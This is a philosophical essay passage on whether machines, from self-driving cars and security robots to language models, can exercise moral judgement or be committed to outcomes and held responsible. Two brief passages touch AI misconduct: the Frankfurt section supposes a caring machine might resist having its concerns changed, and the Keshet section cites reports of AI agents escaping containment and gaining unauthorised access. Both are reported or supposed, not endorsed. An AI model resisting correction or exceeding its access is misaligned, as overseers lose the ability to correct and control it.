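A driver who leaves her lane to let an ambulance through owes nobody anything for doing so, which suggests that she no longer had a reason to stay in it. An atomist can say that the reason still counted and was merely outweighed, but outweighed reasons usually leave some obligation. For example, a man who misses dinner with a friend because he had to drive a neighbour to hospital still owes the friend an explanation.

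Particularists also distinguish reasons from the background facts that change their force. Other traffic is an "enabler" of the reason to keep in lane. Without it, as on a disused airfield, keeping in lane would hardly matter. Fog intensifies the reason to keep in lane. A "defeater" cancels a reason. If a funny remark is offensive, for example, that may cancel the reason to make it.

If any feature can count for an act in one situation and against it in another, and there is no limit to the possible situations, a list of principles will always need more exceptions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* adds that exceptions to exceptions are not unusual, and the ambulance on the hard shoulder is one. But holism claims only that such changes are possible, so a holist can accept that some feature, such as cruelty, does in fact always count against an act.

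### Virtue and skill

John McDowell drew on Aristotle to reach a similar conclusion. "Virtue and Reason" (1979) states that "the best generalizations about how one should behave hold only for the most part". He thought that if a thoughtful person tried to write down everything virtue requires, cases would inevitably turn up in which applying the rules mechanically would strike her as wrong. In his view, that judgement would come from her being the kind of person who sees situations in a certain way, and could not come from the rules themselves.

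This describes experience well, but it doesn't show that there are no rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports the reply that a fluent speaker can see that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule of grammar it breaks.

McDowell also relied on Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who adds 2 correctly up to 1,000 and then goes wrong. A rule doesn't determine how it should be applied, so competence with a concept can't consist entirely in having rules. But this is true of every concept, including "bus" and "pedestrian". If moral judgement can't be written as rules only for the same reason that recognising a pedestrian can't, particularists have found nothing special about morality and no special obstacle for machines, because engineers already train software to recognise pedestrians without writing down what a pedestrian looks like.

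The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus based his case for this view on how people acquire skills. He and his brother Stuart described learning to drive in *Mind over Machine* (1986). A novice changes gear at a speed the instructor gave him. With some practice he also listens to the engine. An expert simply drives, and may drive worse if made to attend to the rules she started with. The brothers thought that she had stopped using those rules, rather than learned to run through them very fast, and that her experience of a great many situations now brings the right response to mind directly.

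If moral maturity is like this, a machine that follows instructions would never get past the novice's stage. But Dreyfus was mainly criticising programs of explicit rules, and a network trained on recorded journeys has more in common with his expert than with his novice. His argument applies much better to Uber's 2018 car, which had fixed goals for each kind of object, than to a Waymo car, whose driving is mostly learned.

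### Soldiers who act for the wrong reasons

The fullest argument against machines based on uncodifiability concerns weapons. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) sought an objection to autonomous weapons that better sensors and software could never remove. Philosopher John Danaher's *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) sets out the first part of their case in two premises. The first is that a machine can exercise moral judgement only if people can codify it, that is, reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles. The second is that people can't do so. The argument concludes that no machine can exercise moral judgement.

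Purves and colleagues focus mostly on the second premise, for which they cite McDowell and Dancy among others. They don't commit to a view on what moral judgement requires instead of rules. It might be consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust one's principles and verdicts on cases until they fit together. They think a programmed computer could have none of these.

Danaher thinks both premises rest on very uncertain assumptions, and that there may be ways around the first. Programmers can have a machine infer its own principles from many sample cases, so nobody has to state them. One day they might also copy the workings of a human brain. He is wary of claims about what machines can never do, because such claims "have a tendency to be disproven".

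Even if the premises are true, the machine might do less harm than a person. Purves and colleagues distinguish between empirical mistakes (such as taking a farmer for a soldier), practical mistakes (such as firing too late) and moral mistakes. They accept that machines may make fewer of the first two kinds. Danaher imagines a human soldier who has sound moral judgement but is slow and sees badly, so he picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time. A machine with no moral judgement picks the wrong target 5 per cent of the time, and most people in the village would prefer it.

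Purves and colleagues add a second argument, which assumes that the machine makes no mistakes. They imagine a racist who joins the army because he wants to kill people of a certain race, but who kills only those whom the laws of war allow him to kill. They also imagine a sociopath who obeys the same laws when he kills but is not moved by any moral reason. It seems wrong to send either man to war, even though both kill only lawful targets. They argue that an autonomous weapon, like the sociopath, is not moved by moral reasons. To take something as a reason, an agent needs attitudes such as beliefs about what counts in favour of acting, and they think a machine has none.

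Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, replies that autonomous weapons should be compared with real soldiers, who don't always act ideally either. Purves and colleagues leave room for this reply, because they treat their objection as a strong reason against such weapons that other reasons can outweigh, for example if the machines made far fewer mistakes. They also hope that the objection doesn't rule out driverless cars, whose advantage is that they make fewer empirical and practical mistakes. A driverless taxi seldom has to make the life-and-death decisions that a weapon is built to make.

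The two soldiers differ more in responsibility than they seem to. The racist soldier acts for a terrible reason but is plainly responsible for what he does, so acting for the wrong reasons doesn't stop anyone from being a responsible agent. Only having no reasons at all would do that. Whether a machine has reasons depends on the old dispute about whether it has beliefs and desires, not on whether moral judgement can be written as rules.

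Purves and colleagues also note that a machine might leave a "merit gap", in which something admirable happens and there is nobody to praise. They consider this much less worrying than having nobody to blame, and suggest that people may treat praise and blame differently.

### Better principles

Generalists, who think morality does rest on principles, can say that "keep in lane" was never a serious candidate for one. The woman on the road home had a better principle available, "be where other road users can reasonably expect you to be, and let emergency vehicles through", which gave the right answer throughout. On this view, lane-keeping was only part of the real reason, which also included what the other drivers expected.

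Particularists have two answers. First, such whole reasons are so detailed that they would seldom recur, and it is doubtful that anyone acts on them. The woman thought of little besides the ambulance. Second, the reason given in the improved principle can also count against an action in some cases. If a violent former husband is following her home, the fact that he can predict where her car will be is no reason to go there. Generalists will add an exception for people who mean harm, and particularists will look for another counterexample.

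The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a more direct reply, by the philosophers Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge among others, which accepts holism but denies that particularism follows from it. Kant arguably thought that making someone happy counts in favour of an act only when the act is consistent with the moral law. Happiness then counts in some cases and not others, as holists expect, but a principle determines which. Dancy answered that any principles that survived holism would be "cosmic accidents". Generalists reply that this depends on what goodness is, because if being good just is being a pleasure without malice, a principle stating this is not an accident.

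Generalists also point out that people learn moral sensitivity from a limited number of cases and then apply it to new ones. This would be miraculous, they say, unless a limited number of features mattered and a limited number of others determined, in regular ways, when they did. Critics reply that we learn many things without principles, and that even wise people may fail in utterly new situations. The argument from learning seems the better of the two, because if morality had no pattern at all, children could not learn it any more than machines could. But the argument supports only the existence of a pattern, which may be far too complicated for anyone to write down.

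Selim Berker, another critic of Dancy, argues that if no finite formula can take all the reasons in a case and give the right verdict, it is unclear what it means for a reason to "count in favour" of anything. A shopper can say that a low price counts in favour of a coat because he has some idea how price combines with warmth and fit. If they combined in no pattern that anyone could state, "counts in favour" would be only a metaphor.

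Some philosophers take a position in between. Richard Holton suggests reading "lying is wrong" as "if an act is a lie, and that's it, then it is wrong", where "that's it" means that no other principle takes over. Mark Lance and Margaret Little treat moral principles as true under normal conditions, just as it is true that tigers have stripes even though some are completely white. In a card game that depends on bluffing, conditions aren't normal, and the reason for the rule against deception no longer applies.

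Generalists could win this philosophical argument and still give engineers little help. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes "standards", which explain why acts are right or wrong, from "guides", which help someone decide. "Buy low and sell high" explains success on the stock market but doesn't help an investor decide when to trade. Similarly, "Be where others can reasonably expect you" may be a good standard, but a car still has to work out what others expect. A car applying Holton's version would also have to know that nothing else mattered, which is the judgement particularists were talking about. A rulebook of the kind that nuTonomy's researchers wrote is a guide, and it works because driving presents fewer kinds of case than life as a whole.

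### Training on cases

Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how moral thinking could work without principles. Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor in Ontario, took up the suggestion in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (2006). He trained a small network on short descriptions of one person killing another or letting them die. Each description gave the people involved, the act, and the motive or the result, such as Jill killing Jack in self-defence. Guarini gave the network no rules such as "killing for money is wrong". Instead, he labelled each training case acceptable or unacceptable, and the training procedure adjusted the network until its answers matched the labels.

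The network gave plausible answers about many cases it had not seen in training, though it got some wrong. Guarini concluded that a system can do some non-trivial sorting of moral cases without consulting principles. But he thought that people also reclassify cases, and that principles explain this best. Someone may believe that one killing was acceptable and another was not, and then fail to find any difference between them that matters. To decide which verdict to change, that person has to ask which features count and whether they should count in both cases, which already involves thinking in general terms. The network couldn't reconsider its verdicts this way; they changed when someone retrained it.

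His cases were also very simple. They combined so few people, acts and motives that anyone could write out the network's verdicts as a list of rules afterwards. So the experiment shows that a programmer need not supply moral rules, but it gives little support to the idea that no such rules exist.

Fifteen years later, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle and the University of Washington tried something similar with everyday English. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, describes their system, Delphi, a language model trained on about 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgements. Human raters agreed with its answers about 92 per cent of the time, compared with about 52 per cent for GPT-3, then the best-known language model, without special training.

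Some of Delphi's answers look like holism. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as acceptable, and killing a bear to please your child as wrong, though no programmer had written a rule about bears. But after the researchers put Delphi online, the public soon found that it would approve of genocide "if it makes everybody happy". It also ranked people by race. Phrases about making people happy usually accompany harmless acts, and Delphi had evidently learned that association without whatever allows people to recognise when happiness is irrelevant.

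The researchers added training data to reduce the racism and sexism and put warnings on the site. They published the work again in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, where they presented Delphi as a predictor of the moral judgements of people in the United States that captured little of other cultures. Although Delphi is the best-known attempt to do without rules, they also tested a hybrid that restored some by combining the learned judgements with top-down moral constraints.

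Another difficulty is that the figure of 92 per cent measures agreement with raters, who could be wrong. Tasioulas (2019), in *First Steps Towards an Ethics of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, objects to treating widely held beliefs about value as if they were values, and says that finding ethical standards by crowd-sourcing would turn ethics into "a branch of the public relations industry". This criticism is a little unfair to Delphi, whose makers said they were describing people's judgements, but it is a reasonable warning to anyone who wants to put such a system in charge of something.

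In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, Groff and Symons (2023) argue that more data would not give a machine practical wisdom, which Aristotle distinguished from good habits and which is the power to discern what to do in a particular situation. They are willing to suppose that a machine could match the conduct of a nice teenager, who means well and does the right thing in ordinary cases. But they argue that it could not become a wise adult, because whatever it does derives from rules or from the probabilities in its training set. Their example is Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind trained to follow 19 rules. By their account, it followed the rules fairly reliably but could not decide between them when they conflicted. A wise person choosing between a kind lie and a painful truth can tell whether kindness or honesty matters more in that case.

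They add that the rule "do what the wise person would do" can't be turned into code even though it is short, so the obstacle isn't length or complexity.

Teenagers become wise adults partly by living through more cases, so Groff and Symons need to explain why cases should help the teenager and not the machine. They answer that practical wisdom is a power that doesn't reduce to regular sequences of any kind, and they acknowledge that this commits them to a particular metaphysics. Readers who don't share that metaphysics have little reason to accept the limit on machines. Even with the limit, their conclusion is generous to machines. A nice seventeen-year-old with a driving licence is responsible for how she drives, and people blame her when she drives badly. If a robot taxi could match her in every way that matters, its lack of Aristotelian wisdom would be a weak reason not to hold it responsible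 too.

### Breaking a rule for someone's good

Some engineers keep the rules but let a robot set them aside. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, simulated a robot that reminds an elderly resident to take her medicine. She puts off the first reminder, then acknowledges it, but the robot detects that she hasn't taken the dose. It can report the missed dose to a care worker at once, remind her again, or log it for a care worker to see later in the week. Reporting protects her health but overrides her wishes, and logging does the opposite. Reminding her again is a compromise, but it ends in logging if she keeps ignoring the reminders.

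One of the robot's built-in rules requires it to report a resident who acknowledges a reminder but doesn't take the medicine. Before the robot may bend this rule, two further checks must agree. The first finds the most similar cases in a store of earlier ones, each with the opinion of a care practitioner who has more than ten years' experience. The second uses what Ramanayake and Nallur call the robot's character, which is three numbers for how much weight it gives to the resident's autonomy, how much weight it gives to her wellbeing, and how much risk it will take. The higher the number for a value, the smaller the benefit to that value needed to justify bending the rule.

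Suppose the resident skips one dose of a mild drug. If the home has set autonomy high and the practitioner's opinions on similar cases favour leaving her alone, the robot should log the missed dose and say no more. If she has missed several doses of something important, the program's estimate of her wellbeing falls, which weakens the case for bending the rule.

This is more sensible than reporting her every time. It is also easier to check than a network trained on care workers' behaviour, which, as Ramanayake and Nallur point out, may not act consistently even on cases from its training. Their robot records which stored cases influenced each decision. A K5 built this way might have stopped its patrol in Huntington Park when Cogo Guebara pressed the button, if someone had stored a case like hers.

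But a manager can change this robot's character by typing in a different number. A nurse who decides not to report a missed dose is using her own judgement, and her employer can ask her to defend it. If the robot makes the same decision and the resident falls ill, the people to ask are the manager who chose the numbers, the practitioner who supplied the opinions and the engineers who combined them.

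According to Tasioulas, a judge sentencing an offender often has a range of sentences open to her, none of which is uniquely correct. If she chooses a lenient one out of mercy toward the offender, she expresses her own values. A sentencing program could select the same number of months, but it has no character of its own to express. Some people would prefer the program because it would treat like cases alike, and they might be right to give up mercy for that consistency.

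Companies that make chatbots have also had to choose between fixed limits and judgement. The constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude in January 2026 mostly explains values and reasons and relies on Claude's judgement, but it includes a short list of things Claude must never do, such as helping anyone to build weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic's reason for these limits is that predictability matters most where a mistake would be catastrophic. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rely more on an order of authority. Nobody can override some of OpenAI's rules, but many of the others are defaults that developers and users can change. Like Claude, OpenAI's models are expected to consider the purpose of an instruction as well as its wording. Both companies therefore reserve programmed restraint, or the closest that training can come to it, for the worst cases and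 allow more flexibility elsewhere. Neither document settles whether using that flexibility counts as judgement in the particularist's sense.

### Judgement and unpredictability

Engineers have practical reasons to move away from explicit rules. Vallor and Bekey (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Self-learning Robots*, give the example of a rule that tells a car to signal 75 metres before a right turn. Such rules are useful, but real roads are too varied and ambiguous for them to cover, so a car also has to learn. But even a very good trained network occasionally produces a bizarre result. IBM's Watson beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, yet it answered "Toronto" to a question about US cities. Vallor and Bekey think such surprises are rare but practically impossible to eliminate.

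Even if rules keep a machine from having moral judgement, removing them would not necessarily bring it closer to having any. Particularists claim that good judgement isn't a matter of following rules, but not that acting without rules is enough for it. A fruit machine, for example, follows no moral principles and has no moral judgement.

Unpredictability isn't a sign of wisdom either. Ramanayake and Nallur note that virtue is supposed to make people consistent. A wise person's friends can be sure she won't leave an injured passenger at the kerb, even if they don't know which road she will take to the hospital. Waymo's cars became harder to predict when a new software release made them start passing stopped school buses, but that is no reason to think they had begun to use judgement.

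Unpredictability makes it harder to blame the makers for a particular harm, even if, as Nyholm argues, it doesn't excuse them by itself. But it doesn't make the machine capable of taking over any responsibility the makers no longer bear.

Something closer to Guarini's reclassification would count in a machine's favour. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* describes moral reasoning as a way of stepping back from one's own motivations to choose whether to act on them. A system that always produces the verdict its training favours doesn't do this, whether or not anyone wrote the verdict down as a rule. A responsible agent can notice that two of her own decisions conflict and change one of them.

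This requires some generality, which particularists can accept. A driver who pulls over for an ambulance can say she did so because it needed to get past, without claiming that everybody should always make way for ambulances. But if she says she wouldn't have done the same for a fire engine, and can't point to any difference between the two, people will begin to doubt that this was her reason.

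## The view that responsible agents are committed to outcomes

A driver pulls onto the hard shoulder for an ambulance but sees in her mirror that it still can't get past, because the lorry behind her has no room to pull in. She has already complied with the rule about emergency vehicles, and if that was all she wanted, she has nothing more to do. But if she wanted the ambulance to get through, she will probably drive further along the shoulder to make room for the lorry.

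Some philosophers think that an agent is responsible only if it can care about how things turn out. On this view, a responsible person sees it as her job to achieve the result and tries another method if her usual one fails, whereas a machine under programmed restraint stays within its limits whatever the consequences.

Good people still respect limits. The driver won't ram the lorry out of the way, and a surgeon won't steal one patient's kidney to save another. But people who care about what a limit protects can also notice when keeping to it no longer protects anything.

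### Plans that persist

Being committed to a result takes more than wanting it. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, calls people "planning creatures", who settle in advance what they will do and coordinate their other activities with it. A person can rationally want to play basketball and finish a paper today, even knowing that they can't do both. But it would be irrational to intend both, because intentions serve largely to coordinate what a person does over time, and nobody can coordinate anything around a plan that can't work.

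Trying is also weaker than intending. Bratman imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand, on machines that shut down if he is about to hit both targets. It makes sense for him to try for each target, because aiming at both gives him a better chance of hitting one. But he can't sensibly intend to hit each, since he knows he can't hit both.

In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) describe how adopting a plan affects an agent's later reasoning. A woman who plans to attend a meeting this afternoon has to work out how to get there, but she can ignore invitations that would make her miss it and arrange the rest of her day on the assumption that she will be there. A plan can start out vague. She might plan to read a certain book today without yet deciding whether to buy or borrow it, as long as she decides in time.

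Plans also have to be fairly stable. Deliberation takes time, and an agent that reopened every question whenever the world changed would get little done. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* explains that, on Bratman's view, once you have adopted a plan "you need a special reason to give it up".

Bratman and his co-authors therefore include an override, a set of conditions under which the agent reconsiders a plan in light of an incompatible option. On her way to the meeting, the woman might ignore a sale but stop for a car crash. When one part of a plan fails, the agent looks for another way to achieve the rest. For example, a mother who finds the road to her son's school closed looks for another route to him.

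Bratman and colleagues were designing an architecture for agents, "whether humans or robots", and a self-driving car already does some of what they describe, such as finding another street when one is closed. Bratman (2016) also connects planning with self-governance, which is harder to find in a car. But having a plan that persists and prompts a search for ways to carry it out doesn't by itself distinguish a person from a good route planner. Defenders of the view need a further criterion, and most appeal to caring.

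### Caring and having something at stake

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in "The Importance of What We Care About" (1982) that caring about something makes a person worse off if it comes to harm and better off if it thrives. In later work he added that caring includes wanting to go on caring. A man who craves cigarettes might gladly take a pill to end the craving, but a father who lies awake until his daughter gets home probably wouldn't take one that stopped him caring whether she did, even if it helped him sleep.

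After the school bus violations, Waymo changed what its cars prioritize around a stopped bus and met no resistance from the cars, which is what anyone would want. A machine that cared in Frankfurt's sense might resist having its concerns changed, so companies have a good reason not to build one even if they learn how.

John Haugeland, another American philosopher, wrote in 1979 that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". He was writing about language, and he thought that much of what people say makes sense only to someone with a life to lead and something to lose in it. In "Truth and Rule-Following" (1998) he made commitment a condition of having objective thoughts at all. On his account, a chess player who sees three white kings on the board insists that something has gone wrong and tries to find out what, because there would be no game if such things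 could happen. A scientist whose results contradict her theory checks her instruments, then her assumptions, and may eventually have to give up the theory along with years of work. Haugeland thought that people's claims can be about the world only if they are prepared to insist on getting things right and to accept the loss when they can't.

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the Canadian philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith built on Haugeland's work. He distinguished "reckoning", the kind of calculation computers excel at, from "judgment", which requires a commitment to the world itself and not just to one's own description of it. Uber's test car in Tempe illustrates the difference. Every time its software relabelled the woman crossing the road, it treated her as a new object. A driver who cared whether anybody was there would have taken the changing labels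 as a reason to distrust them and slow down.

Engineers could program a car to slow down whenever an object's label keeps changing, and that would be a good idea. Smith could reply that the car would then respond to one sign of error its engineers had thought of, while a worried driver responds to signs nobody has listed. That is true, but the car's behaviour would differ from the driver's only in degree. Smith himself did not claim that machines could never have judgment.

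### The lorry driver

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known example of a person who treats a result as his own. In "Moral Luck" (1976), a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. He will feel terrible, and in a different way from a passenger or a bystander, because he is the one who did it. Williams called this feeling agent-regret. The driver's friends will tell him, rightly, that he wasn't to blame, but Williams noticed that they would have doubts about him if he agreed too quickly. The driver may also want to do something for the family, even though he knows nothing could make up for the child's death.

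The driver kept every rule, but he still has to live with having killed a child, so being responsible must involve more than keeping rules. When a Waymo car hit a girl who ran out near her school in Santa Monica, it may have driven better than most people would have. Someone at Waymo may have lost sleep over her, but there is no sign that the car drove any differently afterwards, unless an engineer changed its software.

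Few people would want drivers to be without agent-regret, even if it is irrational and a good therapist would try to relieve the driver of it. One reason is that people who mind what they have done tend to take more care beforehand.

A hit-and-run driver who feels nothing is no less responsible than one who feels regret, and most people would blame him more. So the view has to be that a responsible agent is *able* to care about the outcome, whether or not he actually cares or feels regret. The driver presumably is able to care, so other people can fairly demand it of him. This makes commitment rather like reasons-responsiveness, which a person can also have and fail to use.

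### A definition of commitment for machines

Computer scientists have a strong reply, which is that they worked out what commitment is more than thirty years ago and have built software based on their account. *Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) sets out conditions under which an agent may drop a goal. Cohen and Levesque meant these conditions as both a specification for artificial agents and an approximate theory of human action.

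Their central idea is the persistent goal. The agent wants something to be the case, believes that it isn't the case yet, and will not give it up before coming to believe either that it has been achieved or that it never will be. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, sets the definition out in logic. In simpler symbols, an agent has a persistent goal that p when

G(Lp) ∧ B(¬p) ∧ [B(p) ∨ B(□¬p) before ¬G(Lp)].

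G stands for the agent's goals and B for its beliefs. Lp means that p is false now but will be true at some time, and □¬p means that p will always be false. The part in square brackets means that the agent must come to hold one of the two beliefs before it drops the goal.

Suppose a delivery robot has to take a parcel to 14 Mill Lane, so that p is "the parcel is at number 14".

| What happens | What the robot believes about p | What it does with the goal |
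|---|---|---|
| It sets off with the parcel | Not true yet | Adopts it |
| A barrier closes the bridge | Not true yet, but still possible | Keeps it |
| Its planner finds a longer way past the station | Not true yet, but still possible | Keeps it and turns round |
| A café offers it a job that would drain its battery | Not true yet, but still possible | Keeps it and refuses the job |
| The road past the station floods | Impossible tonight, possible tomorrow | Keeps it and waits |
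| A lorry crushes the parcel | Will never be true | Gives it up |

The flood shows how strict the definition is, since the road will not stay impassable for ever. In practice, engineers would probably choose a goal with a deadline, such as "the parcel is at number 14 by six o'clock". The robot could then abandon the delivery and return as soon as it believed it would be late.

The definition depends on the robot's beliefs, even when they are false. If the robot misreads 41 as 14 and leaves the parcel at the wrong house, it believes it has achieved its goal and may drop the goal. The definition does not require it to adopt the goal again when the customer complains.

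Cohen and Levesque then define intending to do something as having a persistent goal of having done it immediately after believing that one was about to do it. If the parcel falls off the robot and a passer-by carries it to number 14, the robot's goal has come true, but the robot has not carried out an intention. *Cohen and Levesque*, a 1994 survey page, lists seven properties of intention that the pair took from Bratman. For example, agents track whether they are succeeding, tend to try again if they fail, and believe that what they intend is possible. They need not intend every side effect they expect, so the robot can expect to wear down its tyres without intending to.

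The robot on its way to Mill Lane therefore does more than stay within limits. When one route fails, it looks for another, much as the mother does on her way to the school. The delivery robot is a counterexample to the view if the view is only that responsible agents, unlike machines, keep pursuing a result.

### Helmut Kohl on Everest

The definition has a flaw that is useful for understanding commitment. Cohen and Levesque proved that a persistent goal will eventually come true if the agent never comes to believe it impossible before dropping it, and is never wrong when it believes the goal has been achieved. Creel describes an objection by another computer scientist, Munindar Singh, who imagined having the persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, be on top of Mount Everest. Singh could never come to believe this impossible and be a perfect judge of whether Kohl was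 there. By the theorem, Kohl would then reach the top, even if neither man had done anything to bring it about.

The proof works because Cohen and Levesque also assume that no agent keeps a goal forever, so Singh will eventually drop this one. Before he does, he must believe either that Kohl has reached the summit or that Kohl never will. The example rules out the second belief, so Singh must come to believe that Kohl is on the summit. Since he is never wrong about that, Kohl is on the summit, and no step of the proof depends on effort.

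Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, fix this by assuming that an agent doesn't put things off for ever. Unless it comes to believe that the goal is impossible, it must at some point have a plan that it believes it is carrying out. They also answer Singh's objection that, under the original definition, an agent can't intend the same action twice in a row, because it believes it has already done it. They propose that an agent intends an action in order to bring something about, so a lumberjack can intend a second stroke of the axe because it will make a deeper cut than the first.

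These changes bring the definition closer to what philosophers mean by commitment to an outcome. Neither storing a goal nor performing an action for its own sake is enough for such a commitment.

### What a person adds

Suppose a courier learns that the parcel she is delivering contains a hunting knife and that the customer has been threatening his wife. The courier hasn't delivered the parcel and still could, so under the definition she would have to carry on, but a decent courier would give up the delivery. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) points out that Cohen and Levesque allow for "other reasons" to abandon a persistent goal but don't analyse them.

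They do let one goal depend on other beliefs and goals. A robot's goal of delivering a parcel could depend on the belief that the customer still wants it, and an engineer could add the belief that nobody will use the contents to hurt anyone. But someone has to think of each condition beforehand, whereas the courier has to recognise a reason to stop that nobody gave her. Particularists raise the same problem about moral rules.

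A person can also see that the stated outcome wasn't the one that mattered. Suppose the parcel contains insulin and a neighbour says the customer was taken to hospital this morning. The robot would still fully achieve its goal by leaving the parcel on the doorstep, whereas a courier who knew what was in it might ring the hospital. Engineers can improve on this too by changing the goal to "the customer has her insulin", but then they need a robot that can find out whether she has it.

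Another difference, Creel notes, is that an agent need not be aware of the condition on dropping its goals, so it can be wrong about its own commitments. People are sometimes wrong about theirs, like a man who says he has given up on his brother and then drives all night to bail him out. But someone who makes a promise normally knows that she has taken on an obligation, and that the other person may complain if she doesn't meet it.

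The computer scientist John McCarthy, whom Creel quotes, thought it legitimate to ascribe intentions to a machine when doing so "expresses the same information about the machine that it expresses about a person". By that test, calling the delivery robot committed is partly legitimate. We mean that the robot, like a courier, will try the station road if the bridge is closed. But when we call a courier committed, we also mean that she will be sorry if the parcel arrives broken and won't pretend that she never had it.

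*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) starts from reports that AI agents had escaped containment and gained unauthorised access. This behaviour shows persistence towards a goal but doesn't settle whether the agents were responsible.

### Keshet's argument

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, by the engineer Keshet (2026), makes the most explicit recent argument linking responsibility to commitment. It argues in four premises that large language models are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

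The first premise is that moral responsibility requires commitment-bearing agency, meaning that an agent's actions express commitments it can answer for. We can blame someone who deliberately deceives a friend because he has committed himself to a course of action, which someone who knocks the friend over during an epileptic seizure has not done. The premise seems right for deliberate wrongs but is less obvious for careless ones. A father who forgets to fasten his daughter's car seat doesn't express a commitment by forgetting. Keshet could say that the father was committed to her safety, or should have been, and failed to live up to that commitment. The premise is plausible if we read it as a claim about what kind of agent someone is rather than about what each of his actions expresses.

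The second premise is that such agency requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity for self-attributed action. A woman who looks into a yard and thinks "there is a dog in the yard" has a thought that is about the dog and means something to her, and she is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer that shows 22°C seems to be about something only because people read it that way, and a wrong reading is a malfunction rather than a mistake. Keshet calls the woman's kind of aboutness intrinsic and the thermometer's derived. Self-attributed action means taking what one does as one's own. For example, a woman who intends to keep a promise can later tell whether she has kept it, and can own up if she hasn't.

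The third premise is that, as far as responsibility is concerned, free will is this kind of agency. To be free in this sense, one need only act for reasons and regard the action as one's own, so a free action can be predictable and caused. This account is sensible, but the argument works without it. If responsibility requires commitment-bearing agency, and that agency requires two things that language models lack, then language models aren't responsible agents, whether or not we call the missing agency free will.

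The fourth premise, that language models lack both things, carries most of the weight. Keshet has several grounds for it:

- A model learns to predict the next piece of a text, so it learns statistical regularities in language and not, in his view, what the words mean.
- It then produces text by drawing each piece from a set of probabilities. The same question can get different answers on different occasions, but a random draw isn't a choice.
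- A model trained only on text connects words with other words and never with the things they stand for. Keshet thinks that adding pictures or sound helps only a little, because the text tends to dominate.
- Models that reason in steps select among several candidate answers by likelihood or consistency, without endorsing one as their own conclusion.

The point about randomness is the most convincing. A man who tosses a coin to decide which of two jobs to turn down is responsible because he agreed to go by the coin, and the coin adds nothing to his responsibility. This shows that sampling isn't enough for choice, but not that a system that uses sampling can't choose. People's nerves have random noise too, and that doesn't show that people can't choose.

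The point about training is weaker. A process can produce traits it doesn't select for. Evolution selected for having descendants, yet it produced creatures who keep promises even when they have no children to benefit. In addition to training current models to predict text, developers commonly reward them for reaching right answers or finishing tasks. This doesn't establish that language models mean what they say, but the claim that they only learned statistics isn't enough to rule it out.

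### From language models to cars

Keshet limits his conclusion to systems that learn by predicting the next item in a sequence and produce output by sampling. Parts of a Waymo car, such as its vision-language model, resemble these systems. The 2018 Uber car's goals and braking limits and a K5's alert rules are explicit settings, so the remarks about sampling do not apply to them.

The argument about words without things applies least well to self-driving cars. A chatbot trained on text may never have encountered a bus, but a Waymo car measures its distance from one many times a second and may hit the bus if the measurement is wrong. Its internal state for "bus" is therefore connected with buses about as firmly as anyone could ask. Someone might still say that the state means nothing *to the car*, but that objection is probably closer to Haugeland's point that nothing is at stake for the car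 in getting it right.

The idea of self-attributed action applies more readily to robots. A Waymo car keeps detailed records of what it did, and its software could easily mark an illegal U-turn as its own rather than some other car's, but that would only identify the vehicle. A driver who tells a police officer "that was me" also accepts that the officer may ask her why she did it and that she may owe someone an apology. Nothing Waymo has published suggests that its cars accept anything like this.

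A language model placed in the car could talk to the officer. Keshet's reply to a similar suggestion is that a model may produce a statement that people ought to keep promises in one conversation and a justification for breaking them in another, without treating either as binding. This isn't decisive, because plenty of people do the same, but a person can be embarrassed into changing her later behaviour when somebody points out the conflict. If a car apologised fluently for a U-turn and made another the next day, the apology would mean very little. If Waymo fixed the fault after the apology, Waymo rather than the car would have acted on the complaint.

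A K5 is much more like the thermometer. It reports a person in the car park at three in the morning because the client has decided that this matters. The robot has nothing at stake in whether the person is an intruder or a nurse coming off her shift.

### Functional roles and feelings

Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. Pain, for example, is the state that injury usually causes and that makes us cry out and avoid what hurt us. On this view, a machine with a state that played the role of commitment would be committed, whatever it was made of.

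Keshet replies that equivalence in input and output doesn't establish that a system's states mean anything to it, but functionalists don't usually claim that it does. They care about how states inside the system affect one another, which can differ greatly between two machines that give the same answers. A better reply to them is to ask how much of the role a given machine fills. A committed person keeps trying, but she also notices when the goal has lost its point, gives up other things for it, accepts criticism when she falls short and tries to make up for failure. The delivery robot keeps trying and, to a small extent, gives up other things for its goal. Functionalists can therefore agree with Keshet about the robots on the street today but disagree about whether a later one could be responsible.

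Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks that no amount of functional organisation is enough for moral agency without feeling. In "Moral zombies" (2021) she imagines beings that behave as we do but have no experiences, and argues that algorithms are like them. In her view, one has to know what pain is like to understand what it is to hurt someone, and a being that feels nothing can't value anything. Its "values" would be items on a list with numerical weights. Without valuing anything, it couldn't act for moral reasons.

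Her description of the list fits nuTonomy's rulebooks well, and also the medicine-reminding robot with its three-number character.

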